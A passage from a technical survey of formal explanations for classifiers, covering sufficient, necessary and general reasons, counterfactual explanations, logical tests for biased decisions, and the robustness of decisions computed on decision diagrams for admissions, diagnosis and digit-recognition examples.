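Darwiche and Hirth also use the complete reason to give two everyday phrases an exact meaning. Their examples concern two other admissions classifiers, the second of which has an extra feature R for applicants from a rich hometown:

Δ₁ = E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W)

Δ₂ = E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W ∨ R)

A classifier makes a decision "because τ" if the term τ is the complete reason, meaning the only sufficient reason. Susan passed the exam, is a first-time applicant and has a good grade average but no work experience. Δ₁ admits her because she passed the exam and has a good grade average. Greg differs from Susan only in that he has applied before and has work experience. He has three sufficient reasons, E ∧ ¬F, E ∧ G and E ∧ W, so no "because" statement is true of his admission. This use of "because" is stricter than in ordinary speech, where people often give one reason among several.

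The second phrase is "the decision would stand even if ... because ...". To test such a statement, we change the features after "even if", keep all the others, and check whether the term after "because" is the complete reason for the new instance. Susan comes from a rich hometown, so the decision of Δ₂ to admit her has two sufficient reasons, E ∧ G and E ∧ R. If we make her grade average poor, E ∧ R becomes the complete reason. She would therefore be admitted even if she had a poor grade average, because she passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown.

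In the running example, we cannot say that the classifier admits the applicant who is positive on everything "because" of any set of facts, but we can make four "even if" statements about single features. For example, the applicant would get in even without passing the exam, because of W and G. Some decisions would stay the same after a feature changes, but have no such "because". For example, the applicant with no positive features would still be rejected if they had work experience, but that rejection has two sufficient reasons, ¬F ∧ ¬G and ¬E ∧ ¬G.

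With a reason circuit of size n, checking either kind of statement takes time proportional to n times the number of values in τ. For "even if" statements, that time includes computing a new complete reason for the changed instance.

All these statements describe the classifier's decision function and do not predict what would happen to a person who tried to change. A causal counterfactual describes what would have happened if an applicant had taken a job, including any effect on their other features. For the rejected applicant whose only positive feature is a good grade average, the necessary reason ¬W correctly implies that the classifier would admit them if they had work experience and their other features stayed the same. But if working left less time for study and their grade average fell below the university's expectation, W would be their only positive feature and the university would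 reject them again. A necessary reason may also involve a change that is impossible. This applicant's other necessary reason, ¬F ∨ ¬E, involves becoming a first-time applicant, which nobody who has already applied can do.

### What goes wrong with more than two values

The guarantee that violating a necessary reason reverses the decision depends on every feature having two values. Darwiche and Ji show this with a classifier that uses an SAT score (below 1450 or not), a grade average (low, medium or high), an essay and an interview. It rejects an applicant with a score below 1450, a medium grade average, a failed essay and a failed interview. The rejection has three necessary reasons:

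- the interview was a failure
- the score is below 1450 or the essay was a failure
- the grade average is medium or the essay was a failure

Passing the interview would get the applicant in, as would raising the score and passing the essay. The third clause can be violated in two ways. With a high grade average and a passed essay, the applicant gets in. With a low grade average and a passed essay, the applicant is still rejected, but for a different reason, because the facts the old and new applicants share (the low score and the failed interview) do not guarantee a rejection.

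A necessary reason therefore guarantees less when features have several values. At least one way of violating it changes the decision, and every other way either changes the decision or leaves it the same for different reasons. The clause does not show which violations change the decision.

Sufficient reasons also become too narrow, because complete reasons may contain only literals that appear in the instance. One of the two sufficient reasons for this rejection consists of the low score, the medium grade average and the failed interview. A low average would have led to the same decision, but "low or medium" does not appear in the instance, so the reason cannot include it. Similarly, when a class formula contains "blood pressure is not normal" and the patient's blood pressure is high, the rule for computing the complete reason replaces that literal with "blood pressure is high".

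Ji and Darwiche introduced general reasons in 2023 to keep this information. As Zhang and Darwiche describe it, the general reason is the weakest NNF formula that guarantees the decision and whose literals all follow from the instance. "Not normal" follows from "high", so the general reason can include that literal. Like the complete reason, the general reason takes linear time to compute from an OR-decomposable circuit.

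General sufficient reasons are the variable-minimal prime implicants of the general reason. A prime implicant is variable-minimal if no other prime implicant uses only some of its variables. General necessary reasons are the variable-minimal prime implicates of the general reason. Any change to the features of a general necessary reason that makes it false changes the decision.

### A diagnosis with three possible outcomes

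Zhang and Darwiche illustrate general reasons with the small disease classifier mentioned earlier. It assigns a patient to disease type 0, 1 or 2 based on blood pressure and heart rate, each of which is low, normal or high, and a CT scan that is positive or negative. One patient has high blood pressure, a normal heart rate and a positive scan, and the classifier chooses type 2. The complete reason is

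blood pressure high ∧ (heart rate normal ∨ scan positive).

Its necessary reasons are "blood pressure high" and "heart rate normal or scan positive". Each can be violated without changing the diagnosis. A patient with low blood pressure and otherwise the same results still has type 2, and so does one with a high heart rate and a negative scan.

The general reason is

blood pressure low or high ∧ (heart rate normal or high ∨ (scan positive ∧ blood pressure high)).

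Nine of the 18 possible instances satisfy it, compared with four for the complete reason. It has two general sufficient reasons. The first is that blood pressure is not normal and the heart rate is not low, and the second is that blood pressure is high and the scan is positive.

The prime implicates of the general reason are:

1. Blood pressure is low or high.
2. The scan is positive, or the heart rate is normal or high.
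3. Blood pressure is high, or the heart rate is normal or high.

Clause 3 is not variable-minimal because clause 1 uses blood pressure alone. The only general necessary reasons are therefore clauses 1 and 2, and each can be violated in only one way. The diagnosis is no longer type 2 if blood pressure becomes normal, or if the scan becomes negative and the heart rate becomes low.

With three classes, a patient or doctor may want to know why the diagnosis is this one rather than a particular alternative. Darwiche and Ji answer "why not type 0?" by treating "not type 0" as a class of its own. Its formula is the disjunction of the formulas for types 1 and 2, and the patient satisfies it. Zhang and Darwiche compute the general reason for this class and find three general necessary reasons. Each involves two features, so changing a single result cannot lead to type 0.

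| Changed results | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| blood pressure low | type 2 |
| blood pressure normal | type 1 |
| heart rate high, scan negative | type 2 |
| heart rate low, scan negative | type 0 |
| heart rate low, blood pressure low or normal | type 0 |
| blood pressure normal, scan negative | type 0 |

The second row follows from the two general reasons together. With normal blood pressure, the patient violates a general necessary reason for type 2 but still satisfies the general reason for "not type 0", which leaves type 1. A necessary reason for the original diagnosis would therefore mislead someone who wanted to know what would have to change for a diagnosis of type 0, because the one result that changes the diagnosis by itself changes it to type 1.

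### Formal counterfactual explanations

According to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, the counterfactual "if A were the case, B would be" is true when B holds in the worlds closest (most similar) to ours in which A holds. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, apply this idea to classifiers, following a modal-logic account by Liu and Lorini. They treat instances as worlds and measure the distance between two instances by the number of features on which they differ. A closest-world explanation is the disjunction of all the nearest instances that get a different decision.

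For the applicant who is positive on every feature, the nearest rejected instances are the five in which both features of one pair in the first table become negative. The closest-world explanation therefore covers every necessary reason. For the rejected applicant with only a good grade average, the nearest admitted instance adds work experience. The closest-world explanation leaves out the route through F and E because it takes two changes.

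Ignatiev and his co-authors find that closest-world explanations take a lot of computation, and propose a conjunctive counterfactual explanation instead. It consists of a minimal set of features to change, their new values, and a set of other features that must keep their old values. The new and retained values guarantee a different decision, whatever values the remaining features take. For the applicant with only a good grade average, one such explanation is to gain work experience and keep the grade average. The university then admits the applicant whatever the values of F and E.

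The features to change are exactly those of a necessary reason, so only the guarantee is new, and it comes from a sufficient reason for the new decision. Suppose changing the features in a necessary reason turns instance x into instance y, which gets a different decision. Every sufficient reason for the decision on y must include all the changed features. If it omitted one, we could return that feature to its old value and still get the new decision with fewer changes, which contradicts the minimality of the necessary reason. The unchanged features in the sufficient reason are the ones to keep. A program can therefore find a necessary reason and the resulting y, then compute a sufficient reason for the decision on y by testing only the unchanged features.

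This also removes the ambiguity of necessary reasons when features have several values, because the explanation states the new values. The explanation gives only one way to reach a different decision, whereas a general necessary reason covers every value that would change the current decision. The method requires neither finite features nor a measure of distance.

Ignatiev and colleagues compared the approaches on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using solvers rather than compiled circuits. The times below are for boosted trees, with a limit of five minutes per explanation.

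| Explanation | Finished | Mean seconds | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| one sufficient reason | 3,755 | 1.53 | 0.27 |
| one contrastive explanation | 3,755 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| one conjunctive counterfactual | 3,755 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| closest-world explanation | 3,327 | at least 51.87 | 2.17 |

The closest-world program has to find every nearest instance before it can stop, and in the runs that finished there were up to 17,697 of them. The conjunctive explanations changed two features on average, with a median of one, but they also included features to keep, which brought their average size to 10.2 features.

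The guarantee was weaker for small neural networks. Explanations fixed 22.6 features on average and left only 17 per cent free, compared with 58 per cent for the boosted trees. In 22 per cent of cases the explanation left no feature free, so it described a single instance and was no more informative than an ordinary example. Choosing a y further from the decision boundary reduced that share to 12 per cent.

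The same experiments included DiCE, a widely used tool that searches for nearby instances with a different decision. On average, DiCE was faster on boosted trees (0.48 seconds) but changed more features (2.3, compared with 2.0 for the conjunctive explanations). Ignatiev and colleagues then computed a sufficient reason for each instance that DiCE returned. In 23 per cent of cases, the reason omitted at least one feature that DiCE had changed. By the argument above, a person who followed DiCE's suggestion in those cases would have changed that feature unnecessarily.

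## Detecting biased decisions and biased classifiers

A university may want its admissions classifier to ignore gender, ethnicity or home postcode, which Darwiche and Hirth call protected features. They define a decision as biased if changing only protected features could change it, and a classifier as biased if it makes a biased decision on at least one possible instance. A biased decision can help an applicant as well as harm one.

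Suppose the university decides that previous applications should not count, so first-time status (F) becomes protected in the running example. The sixteen instances form eight pairs that differ only in F. In six pairs both applicants get the same decision. In the other two, F makes the difference:

| Other positive features | First-time applicant | Has applied before |
|---|---|---|
| W, E | admit (0.5642) | reject (0.1218) |
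| E, G | admit (0.6105) | reject (0.1438) |

These four decisions are biased and the other twelve are not.

### Bias and sufficient reasons

Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. If some reason contains none, changing the protected features leaves that reason intact, so the decision stays the same. Conversely, if no change to the protected features affects the decision, the values of the unprotected features alone guarantee it. Removing the unneeded values leaves a sufficient reason without a protected feature.

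The applicant who is positive on everything has W ∧ G as a sufficient reason for admission, so this admission is unbiased. The applicant who lacks only work experience has a single sufficient reason, F ∧ E ∧ G, so that admission is biased. Without F, the probability of the positive class falls from 0.6105 to 0.1438.

A decision can be biased even if its sufficient reasons share no protected feature. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a classifier that admits applicants with a good grade average (G) if they pass the exam, are male (M) or come from a rich hometown (R). Bob has a good grade average, is male and comes from a rich hometown, but failed the exam. The sufficient reasons for his admission are G ∧ M and G ∧ R. Each includes a protected feature, so the decision is biased. Changing only his gender or only his hometown would not change the decision, so an auditor who tested one protected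 feature at a time would miss the bias.

By a second theorem, a classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. One direction follows from the first theorem, since every sufficient reason for a biased decision contains such a feature. Conversely, if a sufficient reason contains protected features, its unprotected part alone does not guarantee the decision, because the reason is minimal. Some instance that includes this part therefore gets a different decision. If we give that instance the protected values from the reason, it contains the whole reason and gets the original decision. Only protected features have changed, so the classifier is biased.

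This theorem can show that a classifier is biased even when the decision being examined is not. The applicant who is positive on everything also has the sufficient reason W ∧ F ∧ E. F cannot be dropped from this reason, because the classifier rejects the applicant with only W and E. Nine of the sixteen decisions have a sufficient reason that includes F, although only four are biased. The other seven decisions do not reveal the classifier's bias, so an explanation without F for one applicant is little evidence of how the classifier treats others.

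### Testing a decision with a circuit

The complete reason combines all the sufficient reasons in one formula, so we can use it to test a decision for bias without listing them. We replace every literal of an unprotected feature with true. The resulting formula is always true exactly when some sufficient reason contains only unprotected features, so the decision is biased exactly when the formula is not always true. For the applicant with F, E and G, the complete reason F ∧ E ∧ G becomes F, which can be false, so the decision is biased. For the applicant who is positive on everything, the sufficient reason W ∧ G becomes true, which makes the whole formula true, so the decision is not biased.

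Because a reason circuit is monotone, the whole test takes one pass through the circuit, with the applicant's unprotected literals set to true and the protected ones set to false. This takes linear time, however many sufficient reasons or protected features there are.

For one protected feature with two values, the circuit is hardly needed, since we can rerun the classifier with the other value. With ten such features, checking every combination takes 1,024 runs, while the circuit still needs one pass. A solver that finds a single sufficient reason can also determine whether a decision is biased if it tries to delete the protected values first. If the decision is unbiased, all those deletions succeed. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) also uses a deletion algorithm. If such an algorithm tries other values first, a protected feature may appear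 in the reason for an unbiased decision.

Darwiche and Hirth's case study uses an admissions classifier that is not monotone:

(E ∧ ((F ∧ (G ∨ W)) ∨ (¬F ∧ R))) ∨ (G ∧ R ∧ W)

The only protected feature is R, which indicates whether an applicant comes from a rich hometown. An applicant who failed the exam can be admitted only with a rich hometown, a good grade average and work experience. The classifier admits all three applicants in the study, each of whom passed the exam and has a good grade average and work experience.

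| Applicant | First-time applicant | Rich hometown | Sufficient reasons | Decision biased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | no | yes | E ∧ G ∧ R; E ∧ R ∧ W; E ∧ R ∧ ¬F; G ∧ R ∧ W | yes |
| Robin | yes | yes | E ∧ F ∧ G; E ∧ F ∧ W; E ∧ G ∧ R; E ∧ R ∧ W; G ∧ R ∧ W | no |
| April | yes | no | E ∧ F ∧ G; E ∧ F ∧ W | no |

Every reason for the decision on Scott contains R, his rich hometown. Without it, the classifier would reject him for having applied before and not coming from a rich hometown. Two of the reasons for the decision on Robin omit R, so that decision is unbiased, but the other three contain R, so the classifier is biased.

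April's reasons never mention her hometown, so they do not show whether the classifier is biased. Her reason circuit does contain the hometown literal ¬R, but a literal can appear in a circuit without affecting its output, as in X ∨ (X ∧ ¬R). Checking whether protected features appear in the circuit is therefore not a valid test for bias. After the unprotected features are removed, April's circuit is always true, which correctly shows that the decision is unbiased.

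### Testing the whole classifier

As April's case shows, inspecting a few decisions is not enough to show that a classifier is unbiased. With an OBDD for the class formula, we can test for bias by conditioning on each value of a protected feature and comparing the results. In the running example, the classifier admits first-time applicants who satisfy (W ∧ G) ∨ (W ∧ E) ∨ (E ∧ G), but admits others only if they satisfy W ∧ G. The two formulas differ for applicants who passed the exam and have exactly one of W and G. Since OBDDs can be negated and combined efficiently, a program can build a diagram of these applicants and count them. Under the Bayesian network's distribution, they make up 2.8 per cent of all applicants.

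With several protected features, it is enough to test each one separately, provided that the test covers every instance. Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues explain why in *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020). If two instances with the same unprotected values get different decisions, we can turn one into the other by changing one protected feature at a time, and the decision must change at some step. In Bob's case, the classifier still admits him after we change his hometown, but it rejects him when we then change his gender, which exposes the bias.

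Checking whether a classifier is biased is hard in general. Cooper and Bousdira give a short proof in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026). They take any disjunction of terms, add a protected feature X, and define a classifier that returns yes when X or the disjunction is true. This classifier is unbiased exactly when the disjunction is always true, and checking that is coNP-complete. The test is fast on an OBDD because the hard computation was done during compilation.

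### Other work with the same criterion

Ignatiev and colleagues call the criterion fairness through unawareness. The name originally referred to a rule that a program's code must not explicitly use protected features. Their version instead requires the function to give the same decision for any two instances with the same unprotected values. A classifier meets this requirement exactly when it is not biased.

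Ignatiev and colleagues disagree with Darwiche and Hirth about whether some single decisions are biased, or at least leave the question open. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to anyone who is unemployed or a woman, and an unemployed woman applies. The bank would have refused an unemployed man too, but being a woman was also enough for a refusal. Under Darwiche and Hirth's definition, the refusal is unbiased, though the bank's classifier is biased. Ignatiev and colleagues call a decision existentially fair if at least one sufficient reason contains no protected feature, and universally fair if none of them contains one. This refusal is only existentially fair, and universal fairness seems the more useful notion to the applicant, since the bank would still refuse her if she found a job.

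A learning algorithm can also introduce bias that the data do not require. In a dataset of five students, two standard software packages learned a decision tree that used gender alone to predict who would enjoy a hike. A tree that tested only whether the day was sunny and whether there were classes fitted the same five examples perfectly. A classifier can fit a dataset perfectly without being biased unless two examples have the same values for all unprotected features but different outcomes. A program can check for such pairs in linear time.

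*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) applies the criterion to neural networks with numerical outputs. It treats a network as discriminating only if changing the protected values changes the output by more than a small amount, and it also counts how many distinct outputs one person can receive as those values vary. It looks for conditions on the unprotected features under which the network is especially sensitive to the protected ones. For the admissions classifier, "passed the exam and has exactly one of W and G" is such a condition.

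### Differences between groups

The definition compares one applicant with a hypothetical one who differs only in protected features. Statistical parity requires a classifier to admit the same share of each group. The running example shows how much the results of these two tests can differ.

If we delete F from the Bayesian network and keep the other numbers, the new classifier admits exactly the applicants who satisfy W ∧ G. It cannot make a decision that is biased with respect to F, because F is no longer an input. The rates for the two groups can be computed from the network:

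| | First-time applicants | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted by the classifier with F | 59.1% | 13.8% |
| Admitted by the classifier without F | 56.3% | 13.8% |
| Positive class, rejected by the classifier with F | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| Positive class, rejected by the classifier without F | 6.9% | 6.9% |

Removing the bias barely narrows the gap in admissions. In this network, 60 per cent of first-time applicants belong to the positive class, compared with 14 per cent of the others, so first-time applicants more often have work experience and good grades. The gap may be legitimate if the class records who went on to succeed. But if it records whom an earlier committee admitted, and that committee favoured first-time applicants, the new classifier reproduces that preference through W and G.

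The error rates in the last row are equal only because the features in a naive Bayes network are independent once the class is fixed. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of qualified men and 60 per cent of qualified women pass an exam, and that a classifier admits exactly those who pass. No decision is biased with respect to gender, but the classifier rejects 10 per cent of qualified men and 40 per cent of qualified women.

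A classifier can also satisfy statistical parity while making only biased decisions. For example, a classifier could admit the men who pass an exam and the women who fail it. If half the men and half the women pass, it admits half of each group, but every decision is biased because changing only the applicant's gender would reverse it.

Group measures require a probability distribution over applicants, but the test for biased decisions does not. *Justicia*, a formal method for verifying group measures, checks a classifier against the distribution of the data, so its results apply to a particular population. An unbiased decision function, however, remains unbiased whoever applies.

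### Proxies

A proxy is an unprotected feature that carries information about a protected one. Suppose a classifier admits applicants with good grades from certain postcodes, and nearly everyone in those postcodes comes from a rich hometown. If only hometown wealth is protected, the classifier passes the test. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) raises this objection to fairness through unawareness, which prevents direct bias but still lets an algorithm learn indirect bias from related features.

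Darwiche and Hirth would add the proxy to the list of protected features. They name the postcode as an example of a protected feature and note that a feature may become protected only after the classifier is designed. The circuit does not depend on the list, so an auditor can add the postcode and repeat the test without recompiling. Ignatiev and colleagues concede that the protected features may not capture all discriminatory information, but they defend the criterion with a set of axioms for dataset bias that no other definition satisfies.

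Adding proxies to the protected features works when there are few of them and people agree on which they are. But in the running example, 62 per cent of first-time applicants have work experience, compared with 22 per cent of other applicants, and the figures for good grades are similar. If we protected everything correlated with being a first-time applicant (F), the classifier would have no features left to use. When all features are protected, every classifier that doesn't give everyone the same decision is biased.

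Causal definitions of fairness offer a way to choose which features to protect. Counterfactual fairness, proposed by Matt Kusner and three co-authors, compares a person's decision with the one they would have received if a protected feature had been different, including the effects of that difference on other features. Cooper and Bousdira adapt the idea into a logical rule that protects every feature reachable from a protected one in a graph of causes and effects. In their example, maternity leave becomes protected because it depends on gender, but being in employment does not. The rule requires a causal graph, which the classifier does not provide. It also needs exceptions, because practitioners may accept some influences of a protected feature as legitimate. Cooper and Bousdira leave these exceptions to experts in each field.

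### Comparison applicants who cannot exist

A bias test that changes only protected features can produce a person who could not exist. Cooper and Bousdira describe a bonus rule with separate protected yes/no features for male and female, in a dataset where everyone is exactly one of the two. The rule gives a bonus to men who achieve their goals and to women who achieve their goals. Changing the "male" feature to no for a man who achieved his goals makes him neither male nor female, so he gets no bonus. The test therefore reports bias, although for everyone who can exist, the rule depends only on whether they achieve their goals.

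Ignoring impossible people can make a biased decision look unbiased. Suppose the law allows only women to take three months of parental leave, and a classifier refuses a bonus to every woman. To check for bias against a woman who has taken this leave, we would compare her with a man who has also taken it, but no such man can exist. If we compare her only with possible people, the decision looks unbiased.

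*Fairness Invariants* (2026) changes features that depend logically on the protected one, so that "husband" becomes "wife" when the sex changes from male to female. This fixes many comparisons, but someone has to decide which features should change with the protected one.

Cooper and Bousdira use explanations instead of comparisons. They consider only instances that can exist, and discard a sufficient reason if another one applies to strictly more of them. In the parental leave example, having taken the leave guarantees the refusal, because only women can take the leave. But being a woman also guarantees the refusal and covers more people. It is therefore the only reason left, and the refusal counts as unfair.

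This approach can also detect a proxy that is logically linked to a protected feature. In another example, an adoption agency approves a couple only if both partners are of the same race as the child. The protected feature is whether the partners are of the same race as each other. The rule does not use this feature, but no mixed-race couple can satisfy the rule. Every refusal of a mixed-race couple therefore has "the partners are of different races" as one of its reasons. Such a refusal also has a reason without the protected feature, namely that one partner's race differs from the child's, so the rule is existentially but not universally fair. Approving couples with at least one partner of the child's race would be universally fair.

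This method does not cover correlation, which is how proxies such as postcodes are usually linked to protected features. When no constraint connects protected with unprotected features, existential and universal fairness are equivalent to the simple comparison test, and one call to a satisfiability solver can settle all three if the classifier and the constraints can be written as logical formulas. When a constraint does connect them, the method takes much more computation. The best upper bounds that Cooper and Bousdira give for the two explanation-based tests are then at the third and fourth levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which they acknowledge makes the definitions hard to apply in practice.

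## Robustness: how many features must change before the decision does

The test for biased decisions lets only the protected features change. If every feature may change, any decision can be reversed unless the classifier gives all instances the same one, so the number of changes needed is more informative. Shi and colleagues define the robustness of a decision as the smallest number of features that must change to reverse it, which is the Hamming distance from its instance to the nearest instance with a different decision. If all instances get the same decision, the robustness is infinite.

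In the admissions example, the applicant who is positive on every feature has a robustness of 2, because losing any single feature does not lead to rejection but losing some pairs does. If a decision has a robustness of k, no change to fewer than k features can reverse it. Some changes to k features may also leave the decision the same. For example, this applicant is still admitted after losing both F and E.

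For features with two values, the robustness of a decision equals the size of its smallest necessary reason. If the robustness is r, a nearest instance with the other decision differs from the original on r features. The values that the two instances share do not guarantee the original decision, so those r features must include a necessary reason, and the smallest necessary reason has at most r features. It cannot have fewer than r, because flipping exactly the features in a necessary reason always reverses the decision. For example, the necessary reasons of the applicant who is positive on everything all have two features, which agrees with the robustness of 2. Darwiche and Ji's linear pass for the shortest necessary reason therefore also computes robustness.

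### Computing the robustness of one decision

Shi and colleagues prove that, for formulas in general, deciding whether a decision has a robustness of at least k is coNP-complete. A "no" is easy to confirm with an instance that is fewer than k changes away and gets the other decision. To show that a "yes" can be hard to establish, they join a new variable X to a disjunction of terms with "or", a construction that Cooper and Bousdira later used for biased classifiers. If X is true in the chosen instance and the original disjunction has n variables, any instance that makes the new formula false is at most n + 1 changes away. The robustness is therefore greater than n + 1 exactly when the original disjunction is always true, which is coNP-complete to check.

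A satisfiability solver can still find the robustness of many individual decisions. It searches for an instance that differs from the original on at most k features and gets the opposite decision. Repeating the search with different values of k finds the smallest k for which such an instance exists.

*Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives an algorithm that computes robustness on an OBDD in linear time. It works upward from the terminal nodes, finding at each node the fewest features that must change to reach the opposite decision. This number is 0 at a terminal node with the opposite decision and infinite at one with the same decision. At a node that tests X, the algorithm takes the number for the branch that matches the applicant's value of X, and the number for the other branch plus 1, because taking that branch means changing X. The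 smaller of the two is the number for the node.

The table applies this to the applicant who is positive on every feature, using the five-node diagram that tests W, G, F and E in that order. G₁ is the grade node for applicants with work experience, and G₂ is the grade node for those without it.

| Node | Cost of own branch | Cost of other branch, plus 1 | Smaller cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | ∞ (admit) | 0 + 1 = 1 (reject) | 1 |
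| F | 1 (E) | 0 + 1 = 1 (reject) | 1 |
| G₁ | ∞ (admit) | 1 + 1 = 2 (F) | 2 |
| G₂ | 1 (F) | 0 + 1 = 1 (reject) | 1 |
| W | 2 (G₁) | 1 + 1 = 2 (G₂) | 2 |

The count at the root, 2, is the robustness. Following the branches with the lowest counts down from the root gives the nearest rejected instances. For a rejected applicant, the two kinds of ending swap counts. If the only positive feature is a good grade average, the branch that matches the applicant at the root requires two changes, to F and E, and the other branch requires one, so the robustness is 1.

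The same idea works on any AND-decomposable circuit for the opposite class. A literal counts as 0 changes if it is true of the applicant and 1 if it is false. An and-gate adds the counts of its inputs, and an or-gate takes the smallest. Adding is correct because the inputs of an and-gate share no variables, so no change is counted twice and no two changes conflict. For the rejected applicant with only a good grade average, the three terms of Δ require 1, 3 and 2 changes.

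For a naive Bayes classifier, one can find how many features must change without building a circuit. One changes the features in order of how far each moves the log-odds toward the threshold, largest first, and counts the changes until the decision flips. An applicant who is positive on every feature would still be admitted after losing the good grade average, with log-odds of 0.25, but losing any second feature would bring the log-odds below zero.

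### The average over all instances

The robustness of each of the sixteen admissions decisions is 1 or 2.

| Robustness | Admitted, by positive features | Rejected, by positive features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W, F, E; W, F, G; W, E, G; F, E, G; W, G | W, F; W, E; F, E; F, G; E, G; W; G |
| 2 | W, F, E, G | F; E; none |

The values add up to 7 for the admissions and 13 for the rejections, so the average is 20/16 = 1.25. Shi and colleagues call this average the model robustness of the classifier. It measures sensitivity to the applicant's features, which can differ greatly from sensitivity to the network's probabilities. Doubling the prior from 0.25 to 0.50 changes no decision, but 12 of the 16 decisions can each be reversed by changing a single feature.

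With hundreds of features, a program can't compute the average by visiting every instance. Shi and colleagues instead compute a sequence of formulas. The first, h₁, is the class formula for positive decisions. The second, h₂, is true of the instances that still satisfy h₁ whichever single feature we flip. To build h₂, we condition h₁ on X and on ¬X for each feature X, and take the conjunction of all the results. We build h₃ from h₂ in the same way, and so on, so hₖ is true of exactly the positive instances with a robustness of at least k.

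For Δ, the conditions for W, F, E and G are F ∧ E ∧ G, W ∧ G, W ∧ G and W ∧ F ∧ E, respectively. Their conjunction, W ∧ F ∧ E ∧ G, is h₂. No instance satisfies h₃, so the computation stops. Six instances satisfy h₁ and one of them satisfies h₂, so five have a robustness of 1 and one has a robustness of 2. Starting from ¬Δ shows that seven rejected instances have a robustness of 1 and three have a robustness of 2.

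SDDs support each of these operations, but the computation can still become too large. Conjoining two SDDs of sizes s and t takes O(s·t) time, and a long series of conjunctions can take exponential time. Shi and colleagues also prove that computing model robustness is at least as hard as counting. They conjoin an arbitrary set of clauses with a new variable X. Flipping X reverses every positive decision, so every positive instance has a robustness of 1, and the sum of these values equals the number of instances that satisfy the original clauses.

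Model robustness gives every instance the same weight, although some kinds of applicant are much more common than others. According to the Bayesian network, 38 per cent of applicants have no positive features, and 62 per cent receive a decision with a robustness of 2. The average robustness for a randomly chosen applicant is therefore 1.62.

### Two digit classifiers

Shi and colleagues used these algorithms to compare two neural networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 2s in 16 × 16 black-and-white images. The networks had the same architecture, with two layers of small filters that slide over the image, and differed only in the random numbers that initialised training. After training, they replaced each neuron's smooth output function with a step function, so that every neuron outputs 0 or 1, and compiled each network into an SDD.

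| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Model robustness | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Highest robustness of any instance | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness on test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Nodes in the SDD | 1,298 | 203 |

The two networks' accuracies differ by 1.25 percentage points, while their model robustness differs by a factor of 3.3. Shi and colleagues conclude that the first network is preferable because it better resists noise and deliberate manipulation. For some test images, flipping a single pixel changed the second network's decision.

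The gap is smaller for real digits, with the first network only 1.7 times as robust as the second on the test images. Model robustness is an average over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, nearly all of which look like random noise. The second network also makes 1.7 times as many errors as the first, so the first is also the better network by an ordinary accuracy test. The study compares only one pair of networks, so it shows that such a gap can occur but not how often.

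A useless classifier can have high model robustness. For example, a classifier that labels every image except one as a 1 has a model robustness of about 128, because a random image differs from the exception on half of the 256 pixels on average. Shi and colleagues found the same problem in a single decision by a network that was 98.74 per cent accurate at telling 0s from 1s. Three white pixels were a sufficient reason for the network to label one image a 0. When Shi and colleagues filled in the other pixels to make the image look like a 1, the network still labelled it a 0.

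They suggest using the robustness of individual images to examine the training data. Images with low robustness may be anomalies or reveal weak points in the classifier, while images with high robustness show what the classifier treats as typical of a class.

### Counting the changes that reverse a decision

Robustness measures the smallest number of feature changes that would reverse a decision, but not how many different changes of that size would reverse it. Two admitted applicants, one with only W and G and the other with only W, F and E, both have a robustness of 1. Of the four possible single-feature changes, two would reverse the first applicant's decision and three would reverse the second's.

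*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) counts such changes for binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Each neuron tests whether at least k of its inputs have the right sign, which an OBDD can do by keeping a count. An OBDD can also test whether an image is within a given distance of another. The program combines these tests into one OBDD per class, covering only images within that distance, and counts the images in each.

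The program can handle much larger networks when it only has to cover images near a given one. When it had to cover all possible inputs, the largest network it finished had 36 inputs, and the OBDDs required three hours and 153 million nodes. A network with 64 inputs exceeded the eight-hour limit. When the program covered only images within a distance of 4 from a given image, it finished all its cases, including networks with 784 inputs. Within a distance of 6, it finished 48 of 80 cases.

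Zhang and colleagues tested four of the networks on the same ten handwritten digits, one from each class. For a correctly classified image, the robustness is one more than the largest distance at which they found no misclassified image. The table gives counts of the ten images for each network.

| Pixels | Test accuracy | Already misclassified | Robustness 1 | Robustness 2 to 5 | Robustness 7 or more |
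|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71.1% | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 75.2% | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 100 | 77.4% | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 784 | 88.2% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The network in the first row misclassified an average of 45 per cent of the images within a distance of 2. Much of this comes from the six digits that it got wrong before any pixel changed, so the percentage overstates the network's sensitivity to small changes. The average of 97 per cent given for the third network within a distance of 4 must be an error, because the paper's own table of safe distances puts the share at 3 per cent or less for four of the ten digits.

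The counts also show which mistakes occur, which matters when some are more harmful than others. For the 784-pixel network, every misclassified image within a distance of 2 from the digit 1 was labelled a 2.

Zhang and colleagues compared their program, *BDD4BNN*, with NPAQ, which uses the same kind of approximate counting as the study of anchors by Narodytska and colleagues. *BDD4BNN* was between 5 and 1,340 times as fast. Of NPAQ's 115 answers, 26 fell outside the range that the method guarantees. Zhang and colleagues note that this is more than the one in five, or 23 answers, that the guarantee allows, but chance could easily account for the other three.

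### What one flip stands for

Robustness values are comparable only between classifiers with the same features. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the 784-pixel network is more robust than the others, but the 100-pixel images are reduced versions of the same digits, so each of their pixels covers about eight pixels of the full-size image. Seven flips in the larger image may therefore change less of the digit than one flip in the smaller one.

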